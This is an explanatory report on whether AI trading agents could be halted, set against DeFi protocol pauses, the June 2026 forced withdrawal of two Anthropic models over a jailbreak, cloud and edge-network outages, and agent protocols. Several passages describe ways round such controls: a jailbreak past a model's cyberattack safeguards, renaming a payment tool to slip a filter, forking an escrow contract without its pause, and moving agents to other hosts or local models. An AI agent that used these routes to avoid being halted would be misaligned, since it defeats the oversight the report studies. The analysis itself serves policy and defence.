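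Balancer's pause also couldn't protect other exchanges that had copied its code. Bankless counts 27 copies, including Beets on the Sonic network, which lost $3.4 million. Sonic's developers froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours, but the attacker signed an approval that let a different address move the tokens, and 78.5% of the money was lost. Payments over x402 also let one party sign and another submit, so a freeze on agents' wallets would have to block their signatures as well as their own transactions.

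### Berachain stops its whole network

Another copy of Balancer's code ran on Berachain, where about $12 million was at risk. About two hours after the exploit began, Berachain's validators, the computers that agree on which transactions to accept, stopped accepting any. The Block's *Berachain halts network to conduct emergency hard fork* (2025) quotes a project leader known as Smokey The Bera, who admitted that Berachain was less decentralized than Ethereum but called the halt "the responsible move".

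The halt stopped every service on Berachain because of a flaw in one exchange. The Block's *Berachain distributes hard fork binary to address Balancer V2 exploit* (2025) reports that the network was still down the next day because companies that connect other software to it had not yet upgraded. One infrastructure provider, Pinax, did not fully restore its Berachain service until the afternoon of November 6.

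Berachain recovered $12.8 million, according to AMBCrypto, but the halt may not be the only reason. CertiK found that a white hat's bot had intercepted the money and that its operator had promised to return it.

### The Cetus theft of May 2025

An attacker began emptying the pools of Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, at 10:30:50 UTC on May 22, 2025, according to ITC.ua's timeline. Monitoring systems detected unusual activity at 10:40, and Cetus found the source at 10:53. It shut its main pools at 10:57:47, about 27 minutes after the theft began, and disabled all the relevant contracts at 11:20.

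The attacker took about $223 million before the main pools closed, according to Cetus's own account, reported in The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library*. The pause prevented further theft but could not recover the money. The attacker moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum and swapped it for ether. The other $162 million was still on Sui, where the validators could block it.

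According to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*, validators worked with the Sui Foundation to change a configuration file so that their computers would refuse transactions from the attacker's addresses. A validator's influence on Sui depends on its stake, the coins that it and its supporters have committed. A transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so the attacker's transactions could not go through once validators with just over a third refused them.

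ITC.ua reports that validators started refusing the transactions at 12:50, two hours and 19 minutes after the theft began. The Block says they started within an hour and 20 minutes. The timelines differ by almost exactly an hour, so one may contain a mistake.

Blocking the stolen money was much quicker than returning it. Mysten Labs, a company that develops Sui, proposed code that would let a chosen transaction skip the usual signature check, but withdrew it within hours after protests. Five days after the theft, Sui's validators began voting on a similar but narrower upgrade. The Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) describes this upgrade, which let a chosen address act for the attacker in exactly two transactions. Validators with 90.9% of the stake approved it, and the Foundation left its own stake out of the count. The money went to a wallet that needed four of six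 signatures, and Cetus, the Foundation and the auditor OtterSec each held two keys.

The validators on Sui and Berachain acted together, much as stock exchanges do in a market-wide halt, but they had no set threshold for acting and no fixed duration to follow. They decided what to do during the emergency, and reaching agreement took longer than the thefts.

### How often a pause comes in time

Older evidence suggests that pauses usually come too late. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on DeFi, examined 183 victims and found that 87 had a pause function. Only 51 of these used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

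Elem and Talmon's more recent figures are better. They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency measure could have helped in 601 of them. Somebody used such a measure in 130 cases, which accounted for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion at stake. They then studied 52 cases with well-documented timing.

| Who acted | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
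|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Committee with a limited mandate | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Community vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

Success here seems to mean the share of the money saved, since the Cetus case scores 73%, the share that validators froze. The high score for votes is misleading, as Elem and Talmon acknowledge, because most of those five cases involved recovering money after someone else had stopped the attack.

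The two studies are hard to compare. Elem and Talmon measure time from the detection of an attack, and all 52 of their cases involved some intervention. The 2022 survey also counted victims that had a pause function but didn't use it. Pauses have probably become faster since then, but the figures don't show by how much.

Elem and Talmon conclude that faster action saves more money, yet the committees in their sample were slower than the keyholders and saved a larger share. There were only nine committee cases, and the difference may come from the kinds of attack each group faced. Narrow measures, such as freezing an account or one function, also did slightly better on average than stopping a whole protocol or network (43.5% against 40.4%). This suggests that broader halts, which cause more collateral damage, may add little protection.

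Detection may soon be much faster. *DeFiFusion* (2026) presents a system that recognizes price manipulation within seconds of seeing a transaction's records, which could leave time to pause a contract before the transaction is final. Aave's signers would often be too slow to do this. An automatic pause could be fast enough, but each false alarm would then stop the protocol.

### Stolen keys, trapped borrowers and decentralization

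A contributor to the developers' forum thread *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?* warns that someone could time a pause to harm a particular person. For example, a thief with a guardian's keys could stop a borrower from adding collateral just as prices fall. The contributor would therefore require two signatures and keep two signers on call.

Protocols can limit the damage from stolen guardian keys by giving guardians only the power to pause. At Lido, someone who stole the committee's keys could at worst stop withdrawals for 14 days, or less if token holders voted to restart them sooner. Each of Lido's keys works once and expires within a year even if unused. The contract stores the time the pause ends instead of an on/off flag, so withdrawals restart without anyone's permission. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes an arrangement in which three of six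 committee members could pause withdrawals for 11 days.

*Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) adds a waiting period after each restart, during which nobody can pause the contract again. This lets any one trustee stop the contract in an emergency without being able to keep it stopped forever. A pause with a deadline may expire before the repair is ready. Lido addresses this by letting a pause continue beyond its deadline in certain phases of its governance process. Arbitrum's council has far more power than Lido's committee, and a thief with nine of its keys could presumably move other people's money.

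Honest guardians can cause harm too, especially on a lending platform. If a borrower's collateral loses too much value, other people can liquidate it, meaning they force its sale to repay the loan. Normally the borrower can prevent this by repaying some of the loan or adding collateral. In November 2023, Aave's guardian paused several pools after a report of a security flaw. As chvax.eth (2023), in *[ARFC] Authorizing Use of Grace Sentinel* explains, nobody could then repay, add collateral or liquidate. If prices fell during the pause, borrowers could lose their collateral as soon as it ended. Aave's developers therefore built a grace period after the restart, during which borrowers can repay but nobody can liquidate. This protects borrowers but makes lenders wait longer to sell collateral that may still be losing value.

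A more basic objection is that a protocol with a guardian is not really decentralized. Its users have to trust the guardian to be honest and competent, which is the kind of trust DeFi was meant to make unnecessary. Protos' *SUI loses $1B in market cap* criticized the blocking of the Cetus attacker's addresses as "a centralized response to decentralized theft".

The objection is correct, but many blockchains already depend on that kind of trust. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 networks, which found that 16 could freeze funds and another 19 could do so after small changes. Basis Desk reports that 79 of 83 networks built on top of other blockchains can change their software without giving users time to leave first. Balancer's older pools were no longer subject to this sort of control, which left them defenceless. Elem and Talmon recommend that a guardian's power expire only after the code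 has passed specific security tests, and that committees be reapproved regularly.

### What a market for agents could copy

If AI agents traded through a shared escrow contract, which holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers, that contract could include a true circuit breaker. It could stop accepting new orders when payments rose above a published limit, while still paying for finished work and refunding everyone else, much as Balancer's paused pools still allowed withdrawals. The pause could end after 15 minutes unless a committee extended it, and the committee's keys could be barred from moving money.

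A pause on an escrow contract would stop only the trades that pass through that contract. Most x402 payments go directly from buyer to seller through the USDC contract, so there is no escrow to pause. Agents could also move to a copy of the escrow contract with the pause removed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". Such an agent would not have to use a contract that somebody else can stop.

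An escrow contract with a pause would therefore have to offer agents something they can't get from a direct payment. It could refund them for useless data, for example, since x402 has no dispute process.

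## Model providers and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

An agent that pays sellers directly can avoid an escrow contract, but it still needs a model to decide what to buy. Many agents rent one from a model provider, which can refuse their requests. In June 2026 the US government forced one provider, Anthropic, to withdraw its two most capable models from all customers worldwide. The withdrawal took effect within hours and lasted 18 days.

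### What a refused call stops

After every action, an agent's harness sends the model the task, the results so far and a list of available tools, and waits for the next step. If the provider refuses this request, the agent stops, even partway through a task. A busy agent makes a request every few seconds, so a refusal stops it almost at once.

A refusal doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Orders it placed still stand, and a seller can still submit a payment the agent signed. If the agent wrote a script that buys data every hour, the script keeps buying without calling the model. Stopping halfway can also be worse than not starting. An agent told to change a hotel booking might cancel the old room and lose access to its model before it reserves the new one.

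The harness might then try again, wait for a person, or send the same request to another provider, depending on how its owner set it up. If it switches providers, the agent can pick up where it left off, because the harness usually keeps the record of the task.

Providers have several ways to refuse:

| Control | What it stops | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking a key | Software that uses one access code | Other programs that share the code |
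| Suspending a customer | Everything that customer runs on the provider's models | The customer's own users |
| Limiting request rates | Nothing completely, but agents slow down | Other heavy users |
| Refusing a category of use | Requests that a filter recognizes | People whose requests look similar |
| Withdrawing a model | All use of that model | Everyone who relied on it |

Slowing agents might work better in a panic than stopping them, because a slowed agent can still finish its task. The usual way to stop them is to suspend the customer. Weeks before the June withdrawal, Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request, according to a source quoted in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

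### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public, while only a small group of vetted organizations could use Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the US Treasury secretary.

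The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or remove the models, Herrera and Nolan report. A letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, followed at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice" and carried criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

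Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The department had earlier used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

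- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Applying these rules to an online service was new. Someone who prompts Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the model, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still considered the legal basis plausible. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was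 "on very shaky legal ground".

The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An order to stop only trading agents could have the same result if a provider could not tell which customers the order covered.

### The cut-off

Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 p.m., but a minute later the same request returned an error that recommended Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Cutting off his access therefore took about a minute at most. Anthropic probably spent most of the four hours and 38 minutes since the letter deciding how to comply and preparing the change. At the rate of x402's busiest day, agents would have made about 675,000 payments in that time.

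According to an announcement quoted by 9to5Mac, sessions running on Fable 5 would end with an error, and new sessions in Anthropic's own products would start on Opus 4.8 or the customer's default model. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software would get errors until they chose a different model. It was a Friday night, so an unattended agent without a fallback might have stayed idle until Monday.

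Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models were unaffected. Their availability limited the damage, but it also meant that most agents could resume once somebody changed the model setting. To halt agents, a provider would have to refuse calls to all its models.

Withdrawing a single model makes more sense if that model is causing the trouble. Suppose a flaw in the model makes every agent that runs on it bid too much for computing power. Moving those agents to another model could end the overbidding without stopping their other work. The replacement might share the flaw, though, especially if it came from the same company and had similar training.

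### Where the traffic went

Some developers reach models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) used OpenRouter's public data to follow the market through June. The table shows each company's share of the tokens (words and pieces of words) that customers sent to models during the week Fable 5 came out and during the last week of June.

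| Model maker | June 9–15 | June 23–29 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |

The figures don't establish the conclusion in *Quantitative Analysis* that Anthropic's lost share went mainly to GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced on June 16. MiniMax lost 4.3 percentage points over the same two weeks, more than Anthropic's 3.1, although nobody had withdrawn its models. A good new model at a tenth of Fable 5's price would probably have taken customers from every provider even without the withdrawal. Z.ai's rise from zero is also overstated, because the table seems to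 count only GLM-5.2. The daily figures for the older GLM-5.1 imply that Z.ai already had between 1% and 2% of the market.

Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell only about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week Fable 5 launched to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June. That was still roughly a fifth more than in the week before the launch. Many Fable 5 users probably moved to Opus 4.8 or another Anthropic model, as the error message recommended.

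If many agents had been set to switch automatically from Fable 5 to a GLM model, daily GLM traffic should have jumped on June 13. It fell to 42 billion tokens that day, from a usual 63 billion, and fell again on Sunday, June 14. It jumped only on June 16, when GLM-5.1 carried 231 billion tokens. GLM-5.2 replaced GLM-5.1 within days. *Quantitative Analysis* could not determine whether software or people had redirected the traffic to GLM-5.1. But the change came more than three days after the withdrawal, so it looks more like a response to Z.ai's announcement than an automatic reaction to an error.

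OpenRouter's customers may be unusually willing to switch, since easy access to many models is a reason to use the service. Customers with a direct contract and software tuned to one model would probably take longer to switch. The withdrawal hurt Anthropic's revenue growth in June, but growth has since recovered, according to the news article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*.

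### The terms of return

On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable until July 1, the day after the department lifted the controls on both models.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

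The two sides never agreed publicly on how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said it enabled the use of a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is correct, the order removed one product and left the dangerous capability available elsewhere.

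A circuit breaker would have avoided some of this argument because its threshold is set beforehand. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Governments could use an agreed score to decide when to act on a jailbreak, though it would not measure trouble in a market.

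The government's own rules are less clear. The Center for American Progress argues that the June withdrawal in practice turned a voluntary arrangement for reviewing new models into licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had still not published the framework. Providers therefore can't know exactly what would lead to another withdrawal.

### Outages and short halts

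Eighteen days is far longer than any market halt would need to last. Anthropic's outages are a better guide to the effects of a short halt. On February 4, 2026, a 35-minute outage affected its chat site, its programming tool Claude Code and the interface that other companies' software uses, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026). The first public notice came 19 minutes after the outage began.

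Other failures affected particular models. *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an incident on February 16 that took about three hours to resolve, although engineers had a fix in place within the first hour. Another report titled *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) covers about an hour and a half of errors a week later, which also affected Anthropic's service for government. In late March, a network fault disrupted communication between parts of the system that runs the models, according to a postmortem copied by the monitoring site Pingoru (2026).

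Pingoru's *Claude API Outage History* (2026) lists 104 incidents with 40 hours and 9 minutes of downtime, an average of about 23 minutes each. The page gives two different periods for these figures, two years and the time since March 18, 2026, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable failure rate. The list also includes a billing problem, a delay in crediting customers' accounts. Still, businesses that use Claude already have to cope with interruptions about as long as a stock market halt.

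Customers can switch to another provider during outages like these, but they couldn't during a deliberate halt across all providers. A provider would also know about a halt in advance, so it could return an error that gave the reason and the restart time. A harness could then save its work and wait. After an unexplained error, it might keep retrying or switch providers, and thousands of agents retrying at once could slow the restart.

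### Finding the agents that trade

A provider's records include only software that calls its models, so it would not mistake a simple script for an agent, as an x402 facilitator could. The provider can also see the instructions that led to a purchase. If thousands of customers' agents suddenly received the same false report of a shortage, it might notice before the payments began.

But a provider sees market prices only when its customers' agents mention them, and it sees nothing from agents that use other models. A surge in requests about computing power could come from a panic or from the start of the working day. The provider would need data from sellers or payment companies to tell which.

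Picking out the trading agents would also be difficult because purchases take many forms. Providers already use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block certain kinds. After the June order, Anthropic trained one to detect a single known technique, the reported jailbreak. It stops the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked request to Opus 4.8 instead, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

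If purchases were rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocked would not be purchases. Suppose a filter judged 99% of requests correctly, and one request in a thousand involved a purchase. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 of the 100 purchases and 999 other requests.

The list of tools in each request could improve these odds. An agent with a tool called "pay" is easy to spot, and a provider could refuse only requests that include such a tool. But most orders placed by agents on Forter's network went through stores' ordinary web pages, where an agent can shop with the same browser tool it uses for research. An owner could also rename the payment tool to avoid the halt.

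If the filter failed, the provider could stop the trading agents only by cutting off every user. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and its partner Tata Consultancy Services is building products on Claude for healthcare, banks and government. Cutting off every user would interrupt hospital staff and programmers along with the trading agents. The June withdrawal cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

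Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government because it has developers in Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". This was probably an exaggeration, since Opus 4.8 was still available, but a halt on all models would have removed that substitute too.

### How many providers would have to act

A joint halt would be easier to arrange among the few companies that offer the strongest models than among thousands of sellers. Consumer shopping is especially concentrated, with Muse, Grok and ChatGPT placing about 90% of agents' orders on Forter's network around Black Friday. Their makers, Meta, xAI and OpenAI, also develop AI models, so each could probably stop both its shopping product and the model behind it. They would also find the trading agents more easily because they run the shopping services.

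The wider market for models is more spread out. In the last week of June, the three American companies in the OpenRouter table accounted for 29% of tokens and the five Chinese companies for 66%. A U.S. government order covering only American developers would have missed most of that traffic. An order that also covered American companies hosting Chinese models could have reached more of it. But OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. OpenAI had less than 5% of OpenRouter's traffic, yet its annualized revenue is now more than $40 billion.

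Repeated halts would also weaken this chokepoint. *Quantitative Analysis* argues that the June withdrawal made it essential for businesses to have a standby model from another company. Some European lawmakers told reporters that the withdrawal strengthened the case for Europe to develop its own AI. As with Russia's cards, a brief halt would do less to encourage alternatives, but a provider that halted alone would still risk losing business to its rivals.

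Not all agents need a strong model. The technology investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter go to models below the state of the art. The six most popular of these offer about 77% of the performance of the best models at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. An agent that compares two prices for shipping data could probably use one of them, or a small open-weight model on its owner's computer. It would then have little need for the companies that sell the strongest models.

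## Cloud hosts, outages and account removals

An agent that can run without a model provider still needs a computer. Many owners use a cloud host, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) that rents out computers in its data centres. The host can switch off a customer's machines within minutes, but it usually can't tell which machines run agents.

### What a host controls and sees

A cloud host controls the customer's machines, the storage that holds an agent's files and memory, the network addresses the agent uses to reach the internet, and the account used to manage them all. The host can stop one machine, disconnect it while leaving the data in place, or suspend the account and everything in it.

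Stopping the machine is more thorough than refusing calls to a model, because it also stops any scripts the agent left running there. Payments the agent has already signed can still go through.

A cloud host knows who pays the bill, how hard each machine is working and which internet addresses it contacts. It doesn't normally look inside a customer's machine, and it can't read encrypted traffic. An agent's harness spends much of its time waiting for a model's answers, so from outside it looks like any other web application. Frequent connections to a model provider can suggest an agent, but translation services and customer-support chatbots make them too. An agent that runs an open-weight model on the same machine makes no such connections.

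### Edge networks in front of websites

When a website uses an edge network such as Cloudflare, a visitor's request goes first to one of the network's machines, which can answer it from a stored copy, pass it on to the site or refuse it. Cloudflare can therefore block an agent from an online shop that uses its network, whichever host the agent runs on. About 20% of the web relies on Cloudflare, according to Ars Technica's *Widespread Cloudflare outage blamed on mysterious traffic spike*.

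*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, by Cloudflare's chief executive (Prince, 2025), describes how the company filters requests. A machine-learning model gives every request a bot score, an estimate of whether software sent it, and each site's owner decides which scores to block. Some agents sign their requests to identify themselves. A site can charge automated visitors through x402 instead of blocking them.

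Cloudflare could presumably block all automated visitors at every site it serves. This could stop agents that shop through stores' ordinary web pages, as most agents on Forter's network did around Black Friday. It would also stop search engines and the programs companies use to check their own sites. An agent working in its user's own browser might pass as a person.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

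AWS groups its data centres into regions. On October 20, 2025, a fault disrupted its Northern Virginia region, which InfoQ (2025) describes as its most popular. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the fault to the software that maintains DNS records, which translate names into the numerical addresses of machines.

Two copies of a program were updating the address records for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new set of records with an old one. The other copy then deleted the old set as out of date. This left DynamoDB without an address, and the automatic repair system couldn't restore it.

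| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., October 19 | DynamoDB's address disappears |
| 12:38 a.m., October 20 | Engineers find the cause |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore the address |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and begin restarting the software that manages AWS's servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Some new machines start, but many requests fail |
| 10:36 a.m. | New machines start normally, within limits on requests |
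| 1:50 p.m. | AWS finishes removing those limits |
| 2:20 p.m. | The last main services recover |

Engineers fixed the original fault in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the after-effects lasted another 12 hours. During the fault, AWS's management software lost regular contact with the physical servers and couldn't start a new machine on a server until it restored contact. It tried to reach so many servers at once that its attempts timed out and went back into a queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After engineers cleared that queue, another built up in the system that connects new machines to the network.

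Rented machines that were already running stayed up throughout the outage. The failures affected new machines, Lambda (which runs a customer's program only when called) and services that start containers (self-contained packages of software). Amazon's video and music streaming and the messaging service Signal also failed, according to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025).

An agent running on a machine started the day before could therefore have kept buying all night, as long as it didn't need one of the failed services. An agent that starts a new container for each task would probably have stopped. A host could halt agents more gently in the same way, by refusing to start new machines while letting existing ones finish their work. That would limit the number of agents but would not stop runaway agents already running.

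The queues also suggest that restarting would be harder than stopping. If a host paused a whole region for 15 minutes, it might need hours to restore normal service, because all its customers' software would try to resume at once. The host would have to readmit customers in stages.

Customers with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. AWS does not report how customers with a second host fared. They could have moved their work there if their data and software were ready, but Akamai, a competitor of AWS, says some emergency plans relied on AWS controls that had also failed. A second host is useful in an outage only if the customer can switch to it without the first host's help. Customers who prepare for outages this way can also keep running if one host deliberately halts their work.

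### The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Four weeks later, on November 18, Cloudflare's bot-scoring system caused another outage. The scoring model relies on a file that lists the traits to check in each request. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, pushing it from its usual 60 or so traits past the 200 that the software reading it could handle. The software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

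Prince puts the start at 11:20 UTC, though his timeline has the first errors at 11:28. At first the errors came and went, because some of the new files were good and others bad, and the engineers suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

Customers on an older version of the software saw no error pages, but every visitor to their sites received a bot score of zero. Sites that used the scores to block bots also blocked people. A deliberate block on agents would depend on the same scores, so a similar mistake could keep human shoppers out of shops.

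Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel during parts of the outage, because the login page used a Cloudflare security check that had also failed. This made it harder for them to route visitors around Cloudflare. Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) includes advice to buy DNS service from more than one company, which would make rerouting easier.

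Each new version of the bad file spread within minutes, which shows how quickly an edge network can change how it treats visitors everywhere. That speed also makes errors dangerous. On December 5, 2025, another set of configuration changes, meant to protect customers from a newly discovered software flaw, caused an outage of about 25 minutes, according to Cloudflare (2025).

### Amazon's removal of Parler

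AWS deliberately cut off Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, saying that Parler couldn't effectively remove posts that encouraged violence. On January 9, 2021, three days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, AWS told Parler by email that it would suspend the company's account at 11:59 p.m. the next day. Parler went offline on the night of January 10.

Parler argued in court that its contract with AWS gave it 30 days to correct a breach. *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2021) cites another clause, which let AWS suspend or terminate a customer in breach "immediately upon notice". Parler had not denied that some of its users' posts broke AWS's rules.

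Under a similar contract, a host could cut off an agent operator immediately, but only if the operator had broken a rule. Buying too much data is not an obvious breach. However, AWS's policy also prohibited activities that might harm others, which gave AWS considerable discretion.

Parler's website reappeared about a week later with little more than a statement from its chief executive. *Parler reappears, but its full return could take some time* (Lanxon and Thomson, 2021) reports that it had found a new host, DDoS-Guard. The social network itself returned on February 15, five weeks after the cut-off, on machines run by SkySilk, a company near Los Angeles. Its older posts were missing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Right-leaning social network Parler is back online after finding new web host* (2021). NPR's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host* (2021) reports that the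 site was very slow, accepted no new users and didn't seem to work on phones. Apple and Google had also removed Parler from their app stores.

Most agents would probably need far less than five weeks to move. Parler said it had 15 million accounts, and it needed a host that would accept both the traffic and the bad publicity. A small agent consists of some software, a few access keys and a record of its work, so an owner with a backup could set it up at another host in about an hour, and the new host would have no reason to refuse.

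### Customer checks and export rules

A host that checked its customers' identities could more easily keep out an operator it had removed. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would require American hosts to check the identities of foreign customers. The law firm Blank Rome compares these checks to the ones banks carry out. Under the proposal, the department could also bar particular foreigners, or customers in particular countries, from American cloud services. Hosts would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks.

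The Commerce Department's proposal defines cloud services broadly enough to include edge networks and DNS services, as Slack, Duffy and colleagues explain in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. Comments closed in April 2024, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule. *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by the identity-verification company VOVE ID, still described the rule as pending in 2026 and said hosts would have a year to comply.

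Rules on advanced chips have gone further. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that US export controls previously let data centres abroad rent chips to customers who could not have imported them. Since November 19, 2026, a company has needed a licence to supply such chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

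Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The department is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the details may change. The department's January 2026 rule on selling certain chips to China (Federal Register, 2026) also requires the recipients to screen for unauthorized remote users.

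A bill introduced in June 2026 would let hosts voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

These measures are meant to keep computing power from foreign adversaries and would do little to halt trade between agents. An agent that compares prices might use a small part of one ordinary machine, far below the chip rule's threshold. A host could learn from identity checks that several accounts belong to one operator, but not which of them run agents.

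### One operator or thousands of owners

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents on one cloud host, and they flood a shop with false orders. The shop can report the orders' network addresses to the host, which can match them to the company's account. The host can then stop all 10,000 agents within minutes, and the shutdown mainly harms the company and its customers.

If the same 10,000 agents belonged to 10,000 owners at a dozen hosts, each host would have to match its share of the addresses to many separate accounts. Some of the machines would also run a shop's website or a clinic's booking system. Thousands of owners would need a warning or a chance to appeal, and some would move their agents elsewhere while the hosts worked through the list. Shutting down a whole region would avoid this search but cause an outage like the one in October 2025.

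Even the largest cloud host could halt only some agents. In 2021 Parler's lawyers said AWS had a third of the world's cloud business. If agents on rented machines were spread in the same proportions today, a halt by AWS alone would miss two-thirds of them. It might also miss Meta's Muse, the most popular shopping agent, because Meta has its own data centres.

Hosts could limit the disruption to other services by asking customers to keep agents in separate, labelled accounts. In a halt, a host could then suspend only those accounts and leave websites and databases running. Large companies might agree, since this would protect the rest of their business, but a host would have trouble detecting agents that their owners left unlabelled.

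## Agent registries and interoperability protocols

Owners list their agents in a registry themselves, so the registry's operator knows who runs them, while a cloud host has trouble telling which of its customers run agents. But deleting an agent's listing does much less than switching off the machine it runs on.

### Standards without an operator

Before the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connecting ten AI applications to ten tools could take a hundred separate pieces of software. MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, replaces these with one shared message format. A tool's owner runs an MCP server, a program that describes to agents what the tool does and what inputs it needs. For example, a seller of shipping data might offer a tool that takes a port and a date and returns the number of containers.

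Under A2A, a protocol from Google, an agent's owner publishes an Agent Card, a file that gives the agent's address and the jobs it accepts. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and follows its progress. A2A can work together with MCP. For example, a buying agent could hire a research agent over A2A, and the research agent could look up the data over MCP.

Neither protocol has an operator who could pause it. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees MCP and can publish new versions, but programs that follow the old version would keep working.

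Some companies route their agents' messages through a gateway, a server that can log or refuse each one. The gateway's owner could stop all traffic through it in seconds, but neither protocol requires agents to use one. The remaining places for a circuit breaker are the registries that list agents and the issuers that vouch for their identities.

### Who can delist an agent

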